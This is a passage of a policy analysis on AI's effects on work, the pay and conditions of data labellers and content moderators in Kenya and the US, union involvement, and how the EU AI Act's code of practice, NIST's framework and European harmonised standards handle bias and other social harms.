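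A safety institute can replace some of this judgement with experiments. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a trial in which 500 people each did one of four office tasks, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 25 per cent higher on average and earned 61 per cent more points per minute. The results varied by task. People explaining information to others finished 42 per cent faster with the model but did no better work, while people planning and prioritising work showed no measurable gain. AISI calls the results preliminary because the sample was small. The model dated from early 2025 and was far weaker than those available by the end of 2026.

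Even a perfect exposure rating would not show how the employer responds. Suppose the retailer has ten customer service staff, each working 40 hours a week. Of their 400 hours, 290 go to exposed tasks, and a chatbot that halves the time those tasks take saves 145. The retailer could dismiss three people and keep the savings. It could cut everyone's week to 25.5 hours on the same pay, or keep everyone on and answer customers who currently give up waiting. The exposure score is 0.725 in all three cases. The retailer's choice depends partly on whether the staff have a union, how easily they could find other work, and whether sales are growing.

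Exposure may also have no effect, since "exposure is not adoption", as the officials put it. They reported that about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and that fewer than a third of employees in adopting firms used it. These figures date from 2025 and have probably risen, but they are far below the IMF's 67 per cent.

### Pay, contracts and disturbing material

The evidence on data workers is thinner, and most of it comes from small surveys. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, questioned 134 data workers in Kenya, a centre of the outsourcing industry. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, collected 81 responses with the African Content Moderators Union, nearly all from content moderators and mostly in Kenya. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026)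 covers 57 Kenyan data labellers. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 interviews, and *I've Seen Enough* (2025) includes 19 content moderators.

| Survey | Pay | Hours and contracts | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, Kenya | Most common range $200–300 a month | 65 of 134 worked 40–60 hours a week | 60 of 134 saw graphic content daily |
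| Pidoux and colleagues, mostly Kenya | 34 of 58 earned $251–500 a month | 15 of 63 had contracts under three months; 7 had none | 54 of 63 reported high emotional stress |
| WageIndicator, Kenya | Around $200 a month from the main employer or platform | Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month | Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, US | Median $15 an hour | Median of 29 paid hours a week | 23% had health insurance from their employer |
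| *I've Seen Enough*, US moderators | 58% earned at least $90,000 a year | Average of 38 hours a week | 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing images |

These percentages cannot be assumed to hold for all data workers, because workers' groups or unions helped distribute the three Kenyan surveys and the larger American one, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. Of the 81 people who replied to Pidoux and colleagues, 67 were out of work. WageIndicator ran its survey after Meta had ended its contract with Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, and more than 1,000 workers had lost their jobs. Even so, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men it surveyed earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But none of the women and only two in ten of the men earned enough, by WageIndicator's calculation, for a self-employed data worker to cover work costs and living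 expenses.

The surveys are more useful for comparing workers with one another. Wilson and colleagues found no consistent link between exposure to graphic content and pay, even among people with similar hours and experience. Most of the American moderators earned at least 25 times as much as a Kenyan data worker on $300 a month, though both groups included people who saw disturbing material every day. The difference in prices between the countries is smaller than that. Pay in these samples seems to depend much more on where workers live and who employs them than on what they have to look at.

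It is often unclear who the employer is. In the survey by Wilson and colleagues, 51 people said they had worked directly for OpenAI. But Pidoux and colleagues found that some moderators named both an outsourcing company and the platform it served, so some of those 51 may have worked through a subcontractor. The contracts may also be unclear. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), which uses data protection law to examine the contracts, found that some did not define the worker's tasks and others let managers change duties at will. The tasks matter because different kinds of content do different psychological damage. Its researchers point out that no technical obstacle prevents a company from giving its workers a clear contract.

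Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour, and OpenAI said that it has strict rules for suppliers on fair pay and workplace safety. A worker in Kenya who earns $250 a month for a 50-hour week makes about $1.15 an hour. This does not show that either company's suppliers broke its rules, because the surveys do not link each worker's pay to a client.

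More than 100 former content moderators in Kenya have sued Meta and Sama over damage to their mental health and alleged union-busting, and a Spanish court recognised one moderator's trauma as a work injury, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) reports that annotators in the United States are suing Surge AI, a data labelling company, for allegedly misclassifying them as independent contractors.

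### Why a test of the model finds nothing

Employers can treat labellers well or badly without changing the model that engineers train on their labels. Suppose two outsourcing firms give the same labels to the same 10,000 passages. One pays $1.15 an hour on three-month contracts, while the other pays $16 an hour and provides counselling. If engineers train one model on each set, from the same starting point and in exactly the same way, the two models will be identical, so no evaluation could tell them apart.

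Bad working conditions can affect a model's answers if they lead to bad labels. In a survey of American data workers, more than half of those with a time limit for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not had enough training for. A tester might notice the resulting mistakes, but confusing instructions or a difficult subject could cause the same ones, and an exhausted worker may still label everything correctly.

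Safety training depends on this labour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and engineers use these judgments to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Pidoux and colleagues recount a *Time* investigation that found Kenyan employees of Sama earned less than $2 an hour for classifying disturbing content to train ChatGPT's systems. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers, nearly all of whom trained language models. Some had to identify violent responses.

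Automation may not protect data workers from disturbing material. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how software takes over routine annotation and leaves people with more of the hate speech, trauma and simulated attacks.

AISI also relies on paid online participants. It recruited people for its workplace trial through Prolific, a platform named as an employer in the American survey. It did not report their pay in its account of the trial. There is no sign that it paid them badly, but a public institute could easily publish the rate.

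Other methods can examine these conditions rigorously. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford, studied the data company Appen in the Philippines by visiting a site, surveying workers and reading company documents. Appen then made changes, including a forum where workers can discuss company policies. But Fairwork needed Appen's cooperation, and a firm with worse conditions has less reason to let researchers in. AI developers also leave data workers out of most of what they publish about their models, so an outsider may not know which firm to visit.

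### What unions asked for

British unions have concentrated on people who work alongside AI or under its supervision. In April 2024, two weeks after the UK and the United States signed their memorandum, the TUC published a draft bill that would have required employers to consult unions before using high-risk AI at work. The bill would also have given workers the right to have a person review decisions an AI system made about them. This right would limit algorithmic management, in which software allocates shifts, sets pay or recommends dismissals.

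By August 2025, the TUC wanted a say at an earlier stage, when decisions are made about which technologies receive public funding. TUC (2025) called for a "pro-worker AI innovation strategy" and asked ministers to require the main public research bodies to engage with workers and unions when they plan, fund and evaluate technologies that directly affect jobs. This requirement could plausibly cover AISI.

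Ministers accept part of this, for a different reason. They wrote in the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* that companies adopt technology faster and more effectively when workers are involved. Unions would probably agree, but involving staff to speed up adoption does little for staff who think the retailer should not buy the chatbot at all. The draft bill would have given those staff a right to be consulted, but not a veto.

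Unions have had much more access to meetings about work than to meetings about safety. They complained of exclusion from the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the promise to include civil society at Seoul did not mention them. Thirty civil society organisations and eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 safety report. The civil society organisations included Nasscom, which represents India's technology and outsourcing companies, but no trade union, and none of the organisations was there to represent workers. The report's evidence on jobs did receive expert scrutiny from leading labour economists, among them Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

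By contrast, union leaders met technology companies and industry at the UK government's first AI Adoption Summit in June 2026, according to its *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Ministers also announced a £20 million package to help young people find work, and an alliance on early careers with Mike Clancy, head of the union Prospect, as co-chair. Morning Star's *Labour's AI support package lacks 'concrete action,' unions say* reported that the TUC called the announcements "tentative first steps".

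### Whether labour ministries hear in time

Defenders of a narrow safety institute would leave jobs to labour ministries, which can change redundancy rules or pay for retraining, while AISI cannot. But a ministry does not know in advance what the next models will do, so this division of labour works only if the institute tells it.

On 28 January 2026, British ministers launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit in the technology department to monitor the labour market and advise on when new policies were needed. Markson (2026) reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* that Clancy had joined its expert panel. The unit worked with the Treasury and the departments for business, education, and work and pensions. AISI ran its workplace trial with the unit and housed some of the unit's researchers. Officials planned to use AISI's work on capabilities in the unit's regular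 indicators.

In a Lords exchange that February, published by Westminster Brief, a peer asked whether AISI, which was set up for frontier safety, had the expertise to assess risks to jobs, and what consultation it was holding with unions. The minister replied that AISI was "well placed" to work with the unit, and that the unit consulted businesses, academics and "social philosophers". He did not mention unions, although a union leader sat on the unit's panel.

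In June, the unit became part of a larger AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department and chaired by the economist Simon Johnson. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute "follows the model established by" AISI. More than 20 large employers have agreed to share data on how they use AI, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to collaborate. The institute's design complicates the displacement argument, because in this case AISI gave ministers a template for studying a social harm.

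The new institute could correct several faults in exposure estimates. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), says these estimates need evidence of actual deployment and lists questions about wages and how AI divides income between workers and owners. It does not mention bargaining power, though its question on "the conditions for pro-worker AI" could cover it. Like AISI, the institute produces evidence and does not set policy.

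It is harder to establish whether warnings arrive early enough. In July, Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that AISI had evaluated the latest models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Asked about catastrophic risks, he said that AISI shared what it learned with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. Those are the right recipients for findings about cyber-attacks, but neither he nor the published plans described a similar arrangement for telling employment officials, before a release, that a model could do most of a junior accountant's work.

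The published evidence on office tasks has lagged well behind the models. AISI's trial used a model that was about a year old when the unit started. In January, officials wrote that the length of software and research tasks AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. By November, METR, the evaluator behind the estimate, put the doubling time for largely software tasks at about 3.6 months. AISI plans to test agents on the same office tasks with little human help. If it did so before each release and sent the results to the economics institute, labour officials would get some of the notice they need. Companies still give access voluntarily, so officials might lose that notice if a company withdrew it.

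Early warning is also less useful when ministers are still gathering evidence about technology already in use. At the same hearing, the Labour MP Justin Madders said there was "massive inequality in bargaining power" over algorithmic decisions on pay and asked whether the government would legislate. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, pointed to a consultation on workplace monitoring that opened that day and included options from statutory guidance to regulation. Ignorance of frontier models cannot explain the delay, because employers have used such software for years.

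The reply that labour ministries will deal with the problem is much weaker for data workers. The AI Economics Institute is to focus on the British economy, so a labeller in Nairobi falls outside its main subject. Pidoux and colleagues point out that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing companies to create jobs for young people. It may therefore be reluctant to drive them away with strict enforcement. Other governments have been willing to step in. Colombia's labour ministry, for example, has investigated reports of traumatic conditions at the outsourcing company Teleperformance. But an inspector who visits a supplier sees its payroll and premises, while the price and deadlines may be set out in a contract with a client on another continent. The inspector would need to see that contract, and knowing what the client's next model can do would not help.

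## Standards and codes that combine technical and ethical requirements

Some governments and standards bodies have put safety, security, fairness, privacy and copyright into a single document. These documents are the best test of the claim that technical and ethical work can go on together. Their chapter lists are a poor guide to whether they succeed, because a code may describe safety tests in detail but mention fairness only as something for companies to consider.

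### From a principle to proof of compliance

A principle such as equal treatment is too general for an engineer to act on, so lawmakers and standards committees turn it into instructions in five steps: they state the principle, write a requirement, choose a test, set a passing threshold, and decide what counts as proof.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to look for biases likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights group CDT. High-risk AI includes software for recruitment, credit assessment and education.

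Suppose a company trains a recruitment tool on 10,000 past job applications. Employers hired 720 of the 6,000 men who applied, or 12 per cent, and 400 of the 4,000 women, or 10 per cent. The women's hiring rate was 83 per cent of the men's.

| Step | For the recruitment tool | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People have a right to equal treatment | Which groups the right protects, and whether it means equal chances or equal results |
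| Requirement | Examine the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination | How likely is likely enough, and whether the company must also correct what it finds |
| Test | Compare the hiring rates of men and women | Whether to compare all applicants or only equally qualified ones, and who decides which were qualified |
| Threshold | The lower rate must be at least 80 per cent of the higher one | How large a gap women should have to tolerate |
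| Proof | The company records the test and its result | Whether the company may check itself, and who can read the record |

An engineer can calculate that the ratio is 83 per cent, but she cannot calculate whether 80 is the right threshold. If the committee had chosen 90, the same data would fail. She also cannot calculate which test is right, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

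Other judgements look purely statistical. Suppose that 50 of the applicants said they were disabled, and employers hired four of them. Their hiring rate would be 71 per cent of everyone else's, which fails the test, but one more hire would raise the figure to 89 per cent. A committee could exempt small groups because their figures are unstable. Companies would then not fail by chance, but the test would no longer cover the smallest minorities.

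Standards can be legitimate even when science cannot determine their thresholds. Physics cannot determine a speed limit either, but drivers accept it because a public authority sets it openly and can change it. The legitimacy of a standard on bias depends on who picks the test and the threshold, and on whether the people affected can find out about these choices and object to them.

### The American framework

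The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves most of these choices to the users of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The framework lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, and privacy alongside safety and security as characteristics of trustworthy AI, together with reliability, accountability and explainability. It groups organisations' work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Item 2.11 under "measure" is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

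NIST does not set a limit on acceptable bias. An employer with the recruitment data could record a ratio of 83 per cent, judge it tolerable, and still satisfy item 2.11. No official checks the result, because the framework is voluntary and non-binding, as OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) confirms.

Voluntary guidance is easy to adopt, but a government can also rewrite it without passing a law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists among the agency's tasks the White House's instruction to cut subjects such as diversity and misinformation from the framework. The same slide includes support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" and tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. NIST can evidently advance the science of measurement while removing some of the social purposes that science once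 served.

In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revision as in progress. The White House did not tell NIST to remove bias testing, so item 2.11 may survive. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reported that the item was still there in March and that financial regulators still cared about discriminatory results. A bank that answers to those regulators has a reason to test for bias whatever NIST writes, but an employer who followed item 2.11 only as good practice may drop it when the guidance changes.

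### Four risks that companies must always assess

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the code describes how to meet duties that the AI Act imposes on everyone who supplies general-purpose models in the EU. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

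*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has three separately authored chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

Copyright has its own chapter because the Act separately requires every provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, so nobody had to argue that unpaid authors were a safety problem. The chapter covers both how companies collect text from the web and what their models output, including copying that a test for memorisation would miss.

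The full text of the remaining chapter is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident;
- humans lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model;
- the model makes large, sophisticated cyber-attacks possible;
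- someone uses it to manipulate large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Risks to fundamental rights go through a longer process. The company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and economic security. The company then analyses each risk and decides whether it is systemic. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

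A model might rank CVs lower when the applicant's name suggests an ethnic minority. This risk belongs on the company's first list. If thousands of employers use recruitment software built on the model, the effect could be large and widespread. But the bias is probably not specific to the most advanced models, since Coefficient Systems found it in nine ordinary ones. The company could reasonably conclude that the risk is not systemic and take no further action on it.

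CDT objects that fundamental rights risks can come from advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but became more prejudiced against its speakers. This evidence might still not satisfy the code, because growing with a model's capabilities is only a "contributing" characteristic of a risk. The essential characteristic is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

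The code doesn't set fixed thresholds for weapons or cyber-attacks either. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define its own measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. But it cannot leave any of these four out, as it can with other risks.

### The dispute over the third draft

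The third draft, from March 2025, gave fundamental rights less weight than the final code does. It moved them to an appendix of optional risks, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. About sixteen organisations and individuals protested in a letter to the Commission, published as CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights and the European Writers' Council.

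The signatories argued that companies would select risks instead of investigating them. Outside evaluators would then examine only those risks, so even the most careful evaluation could miss a harm the company had left out. The signatories also objected to the drafters' argument that compliance would be easier if the code followed safety frameworks many companies already used. They pointed out that Meta's and Google's frameworks did not cover bias.

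The drafters had a further defence, which was that other laws dealt better with these risks. This is the division-of-labour argument again, and CDT tested it against each law the drafters named:

- The AI Act has separate rules for finished systems, but a product built on a risky model may fall outside them. If the fault lies in the model, the company selling the product may be unable to fix it.
- Data protection law applies to some models and not to others, and regulators have to decide case by case.
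- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

This is a better test of the argument than most because it compares what each law covers with what the code left out, but it considers only the digital laws that the drafters had named. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to an employer who uses a biased tool, though the employer may know very little about the model inside it. Under the third draft, the model's developer would have had to tell the employer little about the training data and nothing about the developer's own checks for bias.

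After the protest, the drafters partly changed the code. In the final version, fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk that every signatory must consider, and the examples include non-discrimination and both kinds of sexual imagery. The drafters did not add any of these to the risks that companies must always assess, and they kept the condition about high-impact capabilities. Members of the European Parliament and others who had negotiated the Act had also written to the Commission with concerns, so civil society groups cannot take all the credit for the change.

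When the code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to say clearly that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They had written the chapter for about five to fifteen companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the chairs feared that this threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. That concern is sensible, but the Commission could address it by raising the threshold, as the chairs also suggested, without adopting a narrow list of harms.

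Dobbe had proposed a different kind of code in February 2025, a month before the third draft. Dobbe argued that technical standards for products would never be sufficient, so the code should add the methods of system safety and treat technical and organisational measures together. The drafters had instead divided these measures between working groups, and Bengio led the one on technical measures. For the recruitment tool, Dobbe's approach might mean training recruiters, restricting some uses of the tool and changing how staff handle its rankings, as well as testing the model. Dobbe offered the approach as a blueprint and did not draft any clauses.

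The final safety chapter takes limited account of how models are used and whom they affect. Signatories must consider the software around a model and monitor the model after release, and they may use interviews or consultations with vulnerable groups to study its effects. But the chapter applies to providers of models, "not AI systems", so it does not cover a recruiter's use of an AI system.

### Signing and enforcing the code

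A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta had not signed any of the code by July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

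xAI's choice fits the suspicion that developers accept safety tests more readily than duties to authors, though one company's choice is weak evidence. It also shows why the underlying law matters, because if the code had been the only source of these duties, xAI could have avoided them by accepting only the technical chapter.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office may also commission independent evaluations that include a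 model's source code.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where these discussions are not sufficient. Researchers and civil society groups have urged the Commission to use those powers "with confidence", but the powers are still too new to tell whether it will.

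The code's wording affects what the AI Office is likely to pursue. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. A company that lists discrimination as a possible risk, applies the three conditions and rules it out has followed the procedure. Officials could dispute how the company classified the risk, but the code gives them no minimum standard for bias to enforce.

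### Standards for high-risk AI

The EU planned much more detailed rules on bias for high-risk systems. The AI Act sets general requirements, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical detail. Once the Commission approves and cites one of these harmonised standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The standards must protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. If they don't address rights sufficiently, the Commission can write its own specifications instead.

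The committee's standards were due in August 2025 but slipped to 2026, as Adam Leon Smith recounted on his blog. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) describes their status as of 10 July 2026.

| Standard | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved by national members; publication expected that summer |
| Computer vision | Public consultation finished; committee working through the comments |
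| Taxonomy | In public consultation |
| Cybersecurity | In public consultation |
| Risk management | In public consultation |
| Logging | In public consultation |
| Bias | With the Commission; public consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | With the Commission; public consultation expected in September |

The two standards most relevant to the recruitment data were among the last to reach the public. Their ethical content may not have slowed them down, since data quality is partly an ordinary engineering subject and the other standards were late too. Several of the standards were not expected until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they missed the law's deadline.

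Legislators then postponed the deadline. The Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member states had formally approved them by July 2026. The rules for recruitment tools and similar systems, originally due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

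This delay is stronger evidence of displacement than anything in the research on conferences and budgets, because the original law shows what would otherwise have happened. Applicants would have been protected against biased training data 16 months earlier under the Act's original date. One stated reason for the delay was that companies should have the standards before the rules applied.

Besides the technical work, Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing, mentions two other causes of the delay, which are late appointments of national authorities and the Commission's wish to reduce the burden on companies. The requirements on cybersecurity and risk management were postponed to the same dates, so safety did not gain at the expense of ethics. The delay shows that a legal right may not take effect until a technical document is ready. Legislators could have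 applied the requirements on time and let companies comply as best they could, though small firms in particular might not have known what counted as an adequate check for bias.

The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, three weeks after the code came out. The drafters wrote the code in only nine months.

### Who writes the standards

Dobbe, citing the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes Europe's AI standards bodies as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. On this account, companies help write the rules for their own products, including rules meant to prevent rights violations. In a related case at the European Ombudsman, a complainant who was preparing a report on the standards process had asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC, and about the range of experts on their joint committee.

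Money is part of the reason for the imbalance. If a standard takes three years and a member spends one day a week on it, the work takes about 140 working days, which a large company can treat as a business expense but a disability charity may be unable to afford. Small companies also have limited time. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, with particular attention to how start-ups and smaller firms were dealing with the planned standards.

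The rush to finish may have made the imbalance worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the committee to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This is an efficient way to complete a document, but the group is unlikely to include anyone who lacked the resources to take part before. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

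A more basic objection is that the committee settles moral questions under technical headings. When its members decide how large a gap in hiring rates is acceptable, they also decide how much unequal treatment job applicants must accept. Engineers have no special authority to make that decision, and the result will affect people who would never read a standard on data quality.

Defenders can point to several safeguards. The drafts go out for public consultation, national members vote on them, and the Commission has to approve the final standards. A court can still find that a company broke the law, because the presumption of compliance can be challenged. Trade unions also take part. The European Trade Union Confederation supports a group on inclusiveness in AI standards and publishes a newsletter to help others follow the work.

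These safeguards are real, but most apply only after the committee has chosen its tests. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that projects under way are confidential and that anyone who wants details must contact a national standards body. A union representative who dislikes a draft is therefore not free to publish it and organise opposition. The groups that objected to the code of practice could do both because its drafts were public.

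### Research priorities agreed in Singapore

Standards and codes that combine technical and ethical requirements depend on research, since a committee cannot require a test that nobody has developed. The Singapore Consensus is the main international statement of what safety researchers should work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July after a conference in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society groups.

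The 2026 edition does include some social harms among its priorities, such as child safety, sexual images, mental health and consumer protection. For mental health, the contributors want trials in real settings with a cautious, gradual release, much as drug companies test medicines. They also made societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because attempts to prevent harm had not been enough.

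The main report has no separate headings for bias, copyright or employment, though its section on assessing effects after release could cover some of them. Its priorities on AI agents in the economy concern making agents reliable and secure enough for businesses to adopt, not the people whose work the agents take over. Its choice of topics resembles AISI's after 2025, which included harms to individual users and threats to the public but not unequal treatment.

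The contributors also say that more science will not be enough. They consider child safety methods comparatively mature and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will use the best ones. The consensus is a non-binding research agenda, so it cannot provide either.

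### What makes a combined instrument work

The EU code protects copyright more strongly than it protects people from bias, although both issues are social harms and both had organised advocates. This is because the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy, whatever it thinks about the risk, while the code's safety chapter requires a provider to manage bias only if it first decides that the bias is systemic. A duty that applies automatically has more effect than an item on a list of risks to consider. The same is true of the NIST framework, where a bank supervised for discrimination has a reason to keep testing that an unsupervised employer lacks.

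Enforcement powers help only if the code sets definite requirements. The AI Office has powers that NIST lacks, and it could use them against a company that skipped an assessment of cyber-attack risks. It would find it much harder to act against a company that considered the risk of discrimination and dismissed it. If the code had required a minimum test for bias, even a crude one, officials would have had a firmer basis for action than a general reference to fundamental rights.

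Affected groups had the most visible influence where they could read the drafts and criticise them in public. After the protest in March 2025, the drafters moved fundamental rights from the optional risks to the types of risk that every signatory has to consider. The unions' influence on the harmonised standards is hard to judge because the work is confidential. Confidentiality also makes a seat on the committee less useful to a union if its representative can't tell members what the committee is about to decide.

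Delays can undo all of this. The Omnibus also contains new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, two of the harms in the civil society letter. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2026 as the date they take effect, a year before the postponed rules on recruitment tools. Legislators can ban outright what nobody defends without waiting for a harmonised standard. Bias in hiring is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a test and a threshold, and the Act will not require the recruitment company to do so until December 2027.
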